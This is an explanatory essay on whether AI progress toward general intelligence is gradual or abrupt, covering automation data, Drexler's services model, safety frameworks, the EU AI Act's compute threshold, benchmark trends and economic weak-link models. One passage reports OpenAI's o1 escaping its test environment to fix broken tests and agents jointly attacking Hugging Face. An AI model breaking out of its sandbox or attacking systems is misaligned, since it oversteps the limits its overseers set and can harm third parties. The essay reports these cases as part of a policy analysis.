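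Pay, employment and two published measures of how vulnerable jobs were to automation explained about 15% of the variation. The 25 most useful features from a large database of job descriptions explained about 55%. These features fitted traditional kinds of automation, and the same ones remained the most useful throughout the 20 years. If a new kind of machine had begun to take over different work, different features should have become important. Instead, the jobs changed in ways that made them easier to automate.

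In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson adds that the overall level of automation showed no net change either, although changes in how people used words could be hiding one. An expert in 2019 might have called an office "slightly automated" that an expert in 1999 would have called "highly automated". The finding about which jobs get automated is more reliable because it depends less on everyone using the same scale. An article from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics also found little sign of a break in employment trends since 1999 in occupations often cited as threatened.

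Scholl and Hanson's data end in 2019, before general-purpose AI was in wide use. Their study shows that people who announced an automation revolution in the 2010s were premature, but not whether one has begun since. It also measures how much work machines do, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the most capable machine is.

### When the comparison with electricity would fail

In his 2026 talk, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example from AI that improves itself. He and Kapoor also expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If it did, that would weaken their claim that people with good tools can keep up.

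Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, thinks that AI mostly follows the pattern of earlier technologies but could still cause a catastrophe. He lists five signs that the pattern has broken:

- Simple forecasts of AI performance suddenly fail in many fields.
- AI systems substantially improve themselves without human oversight.
- Harm grows faster than audits and other safeguards can reduce it.
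- Computing power, energy and data stop limiting progress.
- Schools, labour markets and courts have only months to adapt, when they need years.

Slow adoption makes the last of these less likely, but it does little to prevent the first four.

The choice of view also affects policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to be widely available, partly because when many applications rely on one model, a single flaw can make them all fail, and partly because defenders need good tools. They cautiously support releasing open models, which anyone can download and run. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course if the evidence changes. Governments could stop future releases, but they couldn't take back copies already downloaded.

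## The view that generality is the wrong thing to measure

Some researchers think that breadth is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. In their view, a government deciding which models to keep off the open internet would do better to consider what a system can do in a few hazardous fields, how independently it works and what it has access to than to restrict models once they become general enough.

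### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler made the most detailed case that AI could become general without any single system being general. He argued that people could automate nearly every task with a growing collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and computing power. One service might translate documents, another design aircraft, and a third send each request to the right specialist services. To a customer, the collection could look like one very capable system. Developing new services is also a task, so existing services could gradually take it over.

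Drexler thinks specialisation is worthwhile because no job needs every skill. A translation program would gain nothing from also being able to develop AI. It might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. He also expects engineers to make each service more efficient, leaving it less spare computing power for other tasks.

Bounded services are also easier to check. A human expert keeps learning on the job, but developers can freeze a program after training and test the exact version they will release. They can test its parts separately and reuse those that work. They can also have independently built systems check each other's work, which is harder if one system does everything.

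Drexler warns that AI services could still help criminals, make products more addictive or interact in ways nobody planned. They would also make it easier to build a dangerous general agent, which he thinks someone will probably do unless others prevent it. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Would agents outcompete services?

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI systems that act will outcompete those that only advise. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, which is a large advantage in share trading, for example. It can also learn more efficiently, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem.

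In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought Drexler faced a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Many tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that came from conversations and reading, and that changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the essay. A system can learn its own way of dividing up the work, which often performs better than a division designed by people. But then people may not know what each part does, and they lose much of the ability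 to check it.

Something also has to coordinate the services. A program that directs hundreds of them on long projects would need broad knowledge and the ability to plan far ahead, so it might be much like the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Drexler expects people to keep making strategic decisions themselves, because these usually leave enough time to evaluate advice. Ngo expects competition to push people out of this role. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategy, a company may save time and money by removing the executive and telling the system to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

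Ngo thought safety researchers should concentrate on unified agents even if services came first. As an illustration, reducing a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while reducing a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. Work on a larger danger could therefore be a better use of researchers' time even if it is less likely to succeed.

### What general models changed

In 2018, AI researchers expected collections of systems to reach wide coverage somewhat earlier than any single system. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports 164 complete survey responses from people at three AI conferences. The median respondent expected an even chance within 25 years that AI systems could together do 90% of the tasks people are paid to do. The median was 32.5 years for one broad system to do the same. At 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years. A single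 system that can do 90% of tasks would also satisfy the first question, so the order of the dates is unsurprising, but the small gap suggests that respondents didn't expect a long period of specialised systems before general ones arrived.

Developers then took a more general route than Drexler had imagined in his "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* says his report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Instead, companies train one large model and adapt it to many tasks.

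In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems, whereas a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that combining so many abilities in one system would be needlessly complicated. He now thought language models had weakened that argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. But he pointed out that a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role, so generality can make specialised systems take less work to build.

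Readers of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* disagreed about whether copies of GPT-4 count as many AI systems or one. One commenter argued that the copies had the same memories and nearly the same values, so if they ever sought power they would behave more like a single agent than like competing businesses. The post's author replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service and didn't coordinate with its copies to pursue long-term goals. Human assistants can also do many things, but people still have specialised jobs.

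Since then, companies have turned general models into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that companies do this because customers want agents, and that training on harder problems makes systems more agent-like regardless. One example is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. OpenAI's agents have also jointly attacked Hugging Face, which fits the commenter's worry better than Drexler's hope that systems would check each other.

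Gwern and Ngo therefore predicted more accurately what companies would build. Drexler's safety advice doesn't depend on his forecast, though. A company can still give a general model a narrow job, limit the information it receives and have a different company's model check its work. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity", and says people can steer it through structured workflows without giving it an agenda of its own. But these limits may remove some of the independence that customers pay for.

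### A dangerous specialist and a restricted generalist

Biological design tools show that a narrow system could contribute to a catastrophe. These programs help scientists design proteins and other biological molecules, but they can't drive a car or run a company. Most of their users want to develop medicines or do basic research, but a skilled group with bad intentions might use the same kind of ability to make a pathogen more harmful. An infectious disease can spread around the world, while a robotaxi can hurt only people near it.

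In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that chatbots could increase the number of people able to cause biological harm, while biological design tools could increase the worst harm that experts can cause. The narrower system could therefore be more dangerous in one respect. However, a design tool doesn't carry out an attack by itself, and its user would still need expertise and materials.

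A very broad system can be much less dangerous if it has few ways to act. Suppose a model knows more than any professor about every subject, but only marks exams on a computer with no internet connection. It has no bank account or way to copy itself, and teachers check a sample of its marks. It could still treat students unfairly or mislead the teachers, but a less knowledgeable agent with a company's passwords could do far more damage.

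Breadth still matters, because a general agent can use specialist tools. An agent that can run a scientific program and explain the results may supply expertise its user lacks. Someone who tested the agent and the program separately might miss what they could do together. Breadth is one source of danger among several, and nobody should treat a system as safe just because it is narrow.

### Grading skill, breadth and autonomy separately

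In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. One axis measures performance, and the other separates narrow systems from general ones. Most of the performance levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
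| Emerging | As good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

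A general system has to reach a given standard on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. A system can therefore be superhuman in a few fields and still be rated "emerging" overall, and those fields may be the dangerous ones.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale. At the lower levels, a person uses AI as a tool or asks it for advice. At the next level, the person and the system work as equals, and above that the system leads while the person guides it. At the top, the system works as an independent agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people choose how much independence to give a system. Each level has its own dangers. People who use AI as a tool may lose their skills, those who consult it may trust it too much, and independent agents may pursue goals that people never intended.

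This separation is useful because people often change several things at once when they imagine AGI. For example, RAND compares the economics of a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which AI can work independently at least as well as people and replicate itself. These extremes help economists think, but many real systems will fall between them. A robotaxi has a lot of autonomy but a narrow range of tasks, while a chatbot can handle a wide range of tasks with little autonomy.

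Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, adds in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that AI's abilities are "jagged", or very uneven, and may stay that way. A system can be far better than people at one task and oddly bad at a similar one. This makes it hard to say when a system has become generally intelligent. Astra's mixed test results are a recent example.

Suppose AI reaches expert level in one of 20 important skills every three months. Someone who defines AGI as expert ability in more than half of them will announce it after two years and nine months, while someone who requires all 20 will wait five years. If hacking is the third skill, the danger from hacking arrives after nine months, two years before the first announcement. It arrives more than two years after that announcement if hacking is the last skill.

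### Watching particular abilities

It may therefore make more sense to watch for specific dangerous abilities than to wait for AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes this approach to abilities such as hacking and virology. An AI system that can do the work of an expert virologist could help terrorists even if it can't manage an office. The paper recommends that governments track advanced AI chips, help protect models from theft and give companies incentives to block dangerous requests. It compares blocking requests to synthetic DNA companies refusing orders for known pathogens.

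But Hendrycks and colleagues still think breadth matters. They also worry about superintelligence, because a state that controlled it could speed up every kind of military research at once. They argue that AI's use in so many fields makes its risks harder to predict than those of a specialised tool. A list of dangerous abilities will omit any that its writers didn't foresee.

AI companies have adopted similar lists. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. In each field, a "high" rating means a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "critical" rating means it could create new ones. OpenAI promised to have safeguards ready before releasing a model rated high, and to apply them even during development if the model was rated critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety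 Framework also sets thresholds by field, and its September 2025 version includes harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour.

Astra shows how rating a specific capability differs from testing for AGI. Its critical rating in cybersecurity led OpenAI to restrict its strongest hacking abilities, while the AGI announcement had no such practical consequence. But the rating depends on the company's own judgement, and companies can revise their frameworks when a threshold becomes inconvenient.

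### How the European Union draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for particular applications and general-purpose models. It regulates most applications according to their use. A program that ranks job applicants or decides who receives a public benefit can count as high-risk even if it does nothing else. A similar program that recommends films is subject to far fewer requirements. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but most of those for high-risk applications have not yet taken effect.

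Under the EU's AI Act, a company has extra obligations if its general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which depends mainly on whether the model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because ability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Companies must test designated or qualifying models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

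A common rule of thumb shows where the line falls:

training calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just below the threshold. Training one with 120 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The company then has new legal duties, even though the second model may be only slightly more capable.

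The threshold also becomes less informative as developers get more ability from the same amount of training, and it can miss dangerous specialized systems. A biological design tool may need far less computing power than a large language model, and it isn't general-purpose. The Act doesn't list biological design as a high-risk use, and it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Such a tool could therefore be more dangerous than many models above the threshold while its developer has few obligations under the Act.

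## Does ability jump? Evidence from past technologies and AI tests

A rule with a threshold, such as the EU's threshold for training computation, works best if AI ability rises smoothly, because models just above and just below the threshold then have similar abilities. Yudkowsky expects general ability to jump, while Christiano, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to rise gradually. The history of other technologies shows how often progress jumps, and test scores show whether AI ability has jumped so far.

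### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to the strength of explosives. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched for images of abrupt graphs. From about ninety suggestions, they picked cases that looked likely to contain a jump and had usable data.

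They measured each jump as the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years since the last record. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand well outside it. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events caused all of these jumps.

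Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. By the same measure, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, caused a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message. But it needed 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

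Some jumps come from steady progress that counts only once it passes a threshold. Early aeroplanes got steadily faster, but none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, so ships held the record for the crossing. When an aeroplane first made the trip non-stop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted this, and Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles. An AI agent might likewise improve steadily at every part of a job but set no record for the whole job until it could do the last part.

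Nuclear weapons are a more worrying comparison. They used a newly discovered source of energy, needed a critical mass of material to work, and followed a sharp increase in spending. By the time scientists realised such weapons were possible, it was already worth building them on a huge scale. By contrast, people have discussed AGI for decades, and companies have raised their spending on AI year after year. But Yudkowsky's missing component, if there is one, could have a similar effect.

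### How likely is a jump in AI?

The figure of 32% is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps rather than sampling technologies at random. AI Impacts itself treats the figure as an upper bound at best.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less selective sample, 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author read mainly encyclopedia entries and judged that 12 of the technologies had seen a big jump. The author then assumed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. For AI, the author raised the estimate to 30%, with a 2% chance each year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps, and admitted having no principled method for this. Together these numbers imply a chance of between 5% and 6% in any given decade:

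0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 0.055

This is a rough guess. Someone who had worked on AI Impacts' study replied that the study had already examined eight of the 50 technologies. The author had listed seven of those eight as plausible big jumps, but the study had found jumps in only three of the eight.

AI Impacts' historical study included only two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years. Both are narrow abilities, so they are weak evidence about a system that learns many things at once. In a separate discussion of AGI, AI Impacts wrote that no argument had convinced it that the chance of a large jump was above an "extremely low base rate". It wrote this before finishing the historical study. After the study, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

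AI Impacts rejected, among other arguments, the idea that the world's total intelligence might jump once a company can run thousands of copies of its first AGI. It replied that any software can be copied. A new audio player, for example, spreads to many computers, but it replaces a slightly worse player that was already on them. Copying can therefore make a jump more important only if the first AGI is already far better than the software it replaces.

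Jumps also seem to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect fast progress to continue.

A commenter on the Wikipedia-based estimate doubted that smooth progress matters for safety, and asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. It had not, but a smooth trend would still have helped anyone who could follow it and had time to prepare.

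### Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

As developers train larger language models on more text, the models improve predictably on average, but particular abilities are less predictable. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a typical test of an emergent ability, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then they score well above chance.

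Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that tests that accept only an exact answer show sharp jumps, while the probability a model gives to each correct word rises smoothly.

A shorter version of the job in the march-of-nines example, with ten steps instead of 100, shows the difference.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average score if each step earns a mark | Score if only a perfect answer counts |
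|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Between the second row and the last, the model's success rate on each step rises by 19 percentage points, but its all-or-nothing score rises by almost 80. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned to do the task.

The score may also depend on the worked examples that prompts often include, since larger models are better at learning from them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who concluded that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends that, before claiming a jump, researchers use a continuous score, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples, and look for changes inside the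 model that come before the visible one.

Some jumps remain after such checks. Du and colleagues, also quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, found that certain abilities appear only after a model's error at predicting text falls below a tipping point, and that this point remains when continuous scores are used. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes cases in which training the same kind of model repeatedly from different random starting points produces two groups of results. The average across many runs can rise smoothly even though individual runs jump. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and in models' internal workings during single training runs. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanism.

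Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation therefore covers many but not all of the reported jumps. Kulveit hopes that developers could stop training when results on deception tests begin to worsen, but if a model changed sharply between two tests during training, they would find out only afterward.

Even when the scoring explains a jump, the effect on the world can be sudden. A ten-step attack on a power company works only if the attacker completes every step, so the last column of the table is the one that matters to the company. The smooth score is useful as a warning. A tester who saw the success rate on each step rise from 80% to 90% could have told the company that complete attacks would soon be common.

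METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has tried a graded test of this kind. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, but the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. With a pass mark of 5%, all of them would have failed, and the newer models would have looked no better than the older ones.

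### Three records of AI progress

Three sets of scores help show whether the ability of the best AI systems has jumped. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The third set comes from ARC-AGI-3, a game-like test from ARC Prize.

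| Record | Recent results | What a jump would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025, 167 in September 2026 | One model far above a line that rises about 15 points a year |
| METR's time horizon | 40 minutes in December 2024, 3 hours in August 2025, 12 hours in February 2026 | A model several doublings ahead of one released shortly before |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% in March 2026, 30% in July, 63% in September | A sudden rise after a well-established slower one |

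Epoch's index shows faster progress but no jump. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, estimates that the best score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. At 15 points a year, Astra should have scored about 16 points higher than GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, and it scored 17 points higher. If Astra had been one year ahead of the trend, it would have scored about 181. Because the index combines many tests, this is good evidence against a broad jump by September 2026, but a jump in one field, such as hacking, could have little effect on the total.

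METR's series is harder to interpret. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But METR's range of uncertainty ran from 5 hours to 66. If horizons double every four months, Opus 4.6 was two months ahead of the trend by the central estimate and about a year ahead by the top of the range. By the bottom of the range, it was slightly worse than GPT-5.2.

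AI Impacts' ten-year minimum is also too high for a trend this fast. Task length would double 30 times in ten years, so a model would have to jump from one-minute tasks to tasks that take about 2,000 years to meet it. A jump equal to one year of progress would make the tasks eight times as long, which could be enough to overwhelm the people checking the work.

Later models are near the limit of what METR can measure. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could do tasks of at least 16 hours, and warned that longer estimates were unreliable with its existing tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that the tasks look too easy only because METR asks for 50% success, and that they could still measure plenty of further progress at 80% or 95%. Whether a model seems to have jumped can depend on which success rate is used. According to The Decoder's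 *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but its result at 80% was just 27 minutes, about the same as older models.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that computers score METR's tasks automatically, that the tasks rarely punish mistakes, and that the estimates of how long the tasks take humans come from a very small and biased sample. These are good reasons not to treat a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of ordinary office work. The first two matter less for detecting a jump, because unrealistic tasks can still show that one model is far better than another. The human times are a bigger problem, since a few wrong estimates for the longest tasks could create a bend in the graph or hide one.

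Progress on real work has also been slower than METR's data suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam looked at the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success in the company's own research. Between June and October, this length grew far more slowly than extrapolations from that data had predicted.

Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3, where the best result in ARC Prize's standard set-up went from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. The test is too new to have an established trend. If scores had kept rising at their average rate between March and July, they would have reached 62.7% about three months later than they did. That would be a three-month jump, but it is measured against a line through only two points. The set-up also affects scores: switching to OpenAI's own methods raised Astra's score by more than its lead over July's best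 model.

A newer result suggests that progress has sped up at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a report that METR published on 5 November 2026, after more than two months of access to Anthropic's internal data. On a combined index of test results, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that speed, Anthropic would have been almost a year ahead of its old trend by October 2026. That lead would have built up over twelve months, so the result shows a steeper trend and not necessarily a jump.

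The distinction between a single jump and faster progress depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but he no longer thinks this explanation works once he includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Epoch's steadier trend line compares the best models from all companies, so one company could speed up a good deal without changing the line much.

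### Crashing waves or rising tides?

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of ordinary work, comes from FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It contrasts two ways AI could take over tasks. In a crashing wave, models go quickly from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, they improve at short and long tasks together, so workers have more warning.

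The researchers started with a US Department of Labor database of 18,786 work tasks. They used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model might save workers at least a tenth of their time, and GPT-5 to write realistic examples containing all the necessary information. Five models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 then answered each example. The researchers told the models to use no more than 700 words.

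People with at least six months' experience in the occupation judged the answers without knowing that AI had written them. They estimated how long the task would take a person and rated each answer from 1 to 9, as a manager would see it. An answer succeeded if it scored 7 or more, which meant it was at least "minimally sufficient" and a manager could use it without edits.

To relate success to the length of the task, the researchers used a logistic model:

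ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(task length)

Here p is the chance of success, and the left-hand side is called the log-odds. The slope, β, is the change in log-odds when a task becomes ten times as long. A steep negative slope means success falls quickly as tasks get longer, which can happen when each step depends on the ones before it.

In the first version, published in April 2026, Mertens and colleagues analysed more than 17,000 ratings of over 3,000 tasks and found a slope of −0.31, meaning that the log-odds of success fell by 0.31 when tasks were ten times as long. Models were therefore only a little worse at ten-hour tasks than at one-hour tasks. For example, a model with a 60% success rate at one-hour tasks would succeed at about 52% of ten-hour tasks.

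The revised version of July 2026 has more than 60,000 ratings of 6,648 tasks and a slightly flatter slope of −0.27. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −1.08 when they reanalysed METR's data in the same way. The table shows what each slope implies for a model that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks.

| Length of task | First MIT version (−0.31) | Revised MIT version (−0.27) | METR's data (−1.08) |
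|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 67% | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 52% | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 45% | 47% | 15% |

Suppose a new model matches the old one's success rate on tasks ten times as long. On METR's curve, success at ten-hour tasks would rise from 34% to 60%. On the revised MIT curve, it would rise from 53% to 60%, which many workers might not notice.

Even on the steep curve, AI's success rate on a task would take years to rise from 10% to 90% if the trends continue. That rise is a gain of 4.4 in log-odds. With METR's slope and task length doubling every four months, the log-odds rise by about 1 a year, so it would take around four and a half years. In the revised MIT study, the best models went from about 60% to just over 70% on 90-minute tasks in five quarters, a gain of roughly 0.35 in log-odds a year. At that pace, the rise from 10% to 90% would take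 about 12 years.

The MIT study also gives a doubling time for task length, but this is a misleading measure of speed because success hardly depends on length. A tiny improvement therefore lets a model match its old success rate on much longer tasks. Between the two versions of the study, the estimated doubling time fell from 3.8 months to 2.7, although the yearly gain in success stayed at roughly 8 to 10 or 11 percentage points. The researchers prefer to measure progress by the gain in success.

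Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference between the two curves. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed the slope of its curve. Mistakes in the raters' estimates of task length could explain the gap only if the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about 5.5. Individual models' curves were mostly as flat as the combined one. They think the most likely reason is the kind of task, since METR's software and research problems usually have definite right answers.

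Subject matter alone can't explain the difference, because the MIT study's slope for computing and mathematical jobs was −0.29, close to the average. How each study checks the work may matter more. A computer can run METR's programs and reject one with a hidden mistake. A rater who reads 700 words about a job that would take 20 hours may miss a mistake of the same size, which would make long tasks look easier than they are. But the word limit may have made some long tasks harder, as the researchers point out.

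The revised study projects that, by 2030, models could give minimally sufficient answers 88% to 97% of the time on most tasks of this kind. The researchers regard this as an upper bound, because computing power and algorithms may not keep improving as quickly. Minimal sufficiency is also a modest standard. Across all models, 60% of answers met it, but only 27% were better than an average worker's. Even the best models reached 80% success only on tasks of about five minutes or less. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns against treating the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today.

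The models in the study only had to write one answer. They didn't open files, use other programs, deal with colleagues over several days or recover from their own mistakes. The study is good evidence that AI's ability to produce useful text has risen gradually across many occupations, but weak evidence about agents that work independently for days. It also includes no models released after August 2025, so it can't show whether the pattern continued during Anthropic's faster year or the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores.

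## Do the effects jump when the last human tasks are automated?

AI could improve at ordinary work as gradually as it did in the MIT study and still change the economy abruptly. A firm that has automated nine-tenths of a job still has to employ someone to do the rest, but may need nobody once a machine can do the last tenth. If whole economies work like this, output, wages and workers' bargaining power could change slowly for decades and then very fast.

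### Weak links

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones of Stanford University points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times as productive. A computer can do enormous calculations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth doing.

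Economists call the tasks that limit total output "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the idea largely to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. Better engines or pilots could not have made up for a bad seal. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this principle in 1993.

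How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This is the percentage by which firms shift from one task towards another when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is zero, firms need tasks in fixed proportions, as a carmaker needs exactly four wheels for each car. If it is one or more, an unlimited amount of a single task is enough to make output unlimited. If it is below one, every task is essential and the scarce ones limit output.

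An elasticity of one half makes the arithmetic easy. Set today's output, and the amount of each task that people do today, at 1. Then:

1 ÷ output = the sum, over all tasks, of (share of costs ÷ amount done)

Suppose some tasks account for a share s of today's costs, and AI makes them unlimited and free. Their part of the sum falls to zero, leaving 1 − s, so output rises to 1 ÷ (1 − s) times its current level. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

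That calculation assumes that the workers who used to do the free tasks have nothing useful to do. If they can move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the gain is larger. With half of all tasks free, twice as many people work on each of the others, so output doubles a second time. In general, output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − s)².

| Share of tasks, by cost, that becomes free | Output if freed workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks | Output if they stay idle and the elasticity is 0.3 |
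|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.01 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The limit disappears only when machines can do every task. But an economy 100 times as large as today's would be unrecognisable, so at an elasticity of 0.5 most people would notice a revolution well before the last task was automated. At an elasticity of 0.3, the effect is much more concentrated in the period when the last tasks are automated.

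### Whether the human tasks run out

The table doesn't show change over time. Suppose half of all tasks are already automated at no cost. One economy then automates another 10% of all tasks each year, while a second automates a fifth of its remaining tasks each year. The output figures are based on an elasticity of one half and assume that workers displaced by automation stay idle.

| Year | Tasks left in the first economy | Its output | Tasks left in the second economy | Its output |
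|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 3.3 | 32% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 20% | 5.0 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 4 | 10% | 10.0 | 20% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0% | No limit | 16% | 6.1 |

After one year, nobody could tell the two economies apart. The second grows by 25% every year and never jumps, while the first grows faster each year until, in the fifth, the formula no longer gives a finite answer.

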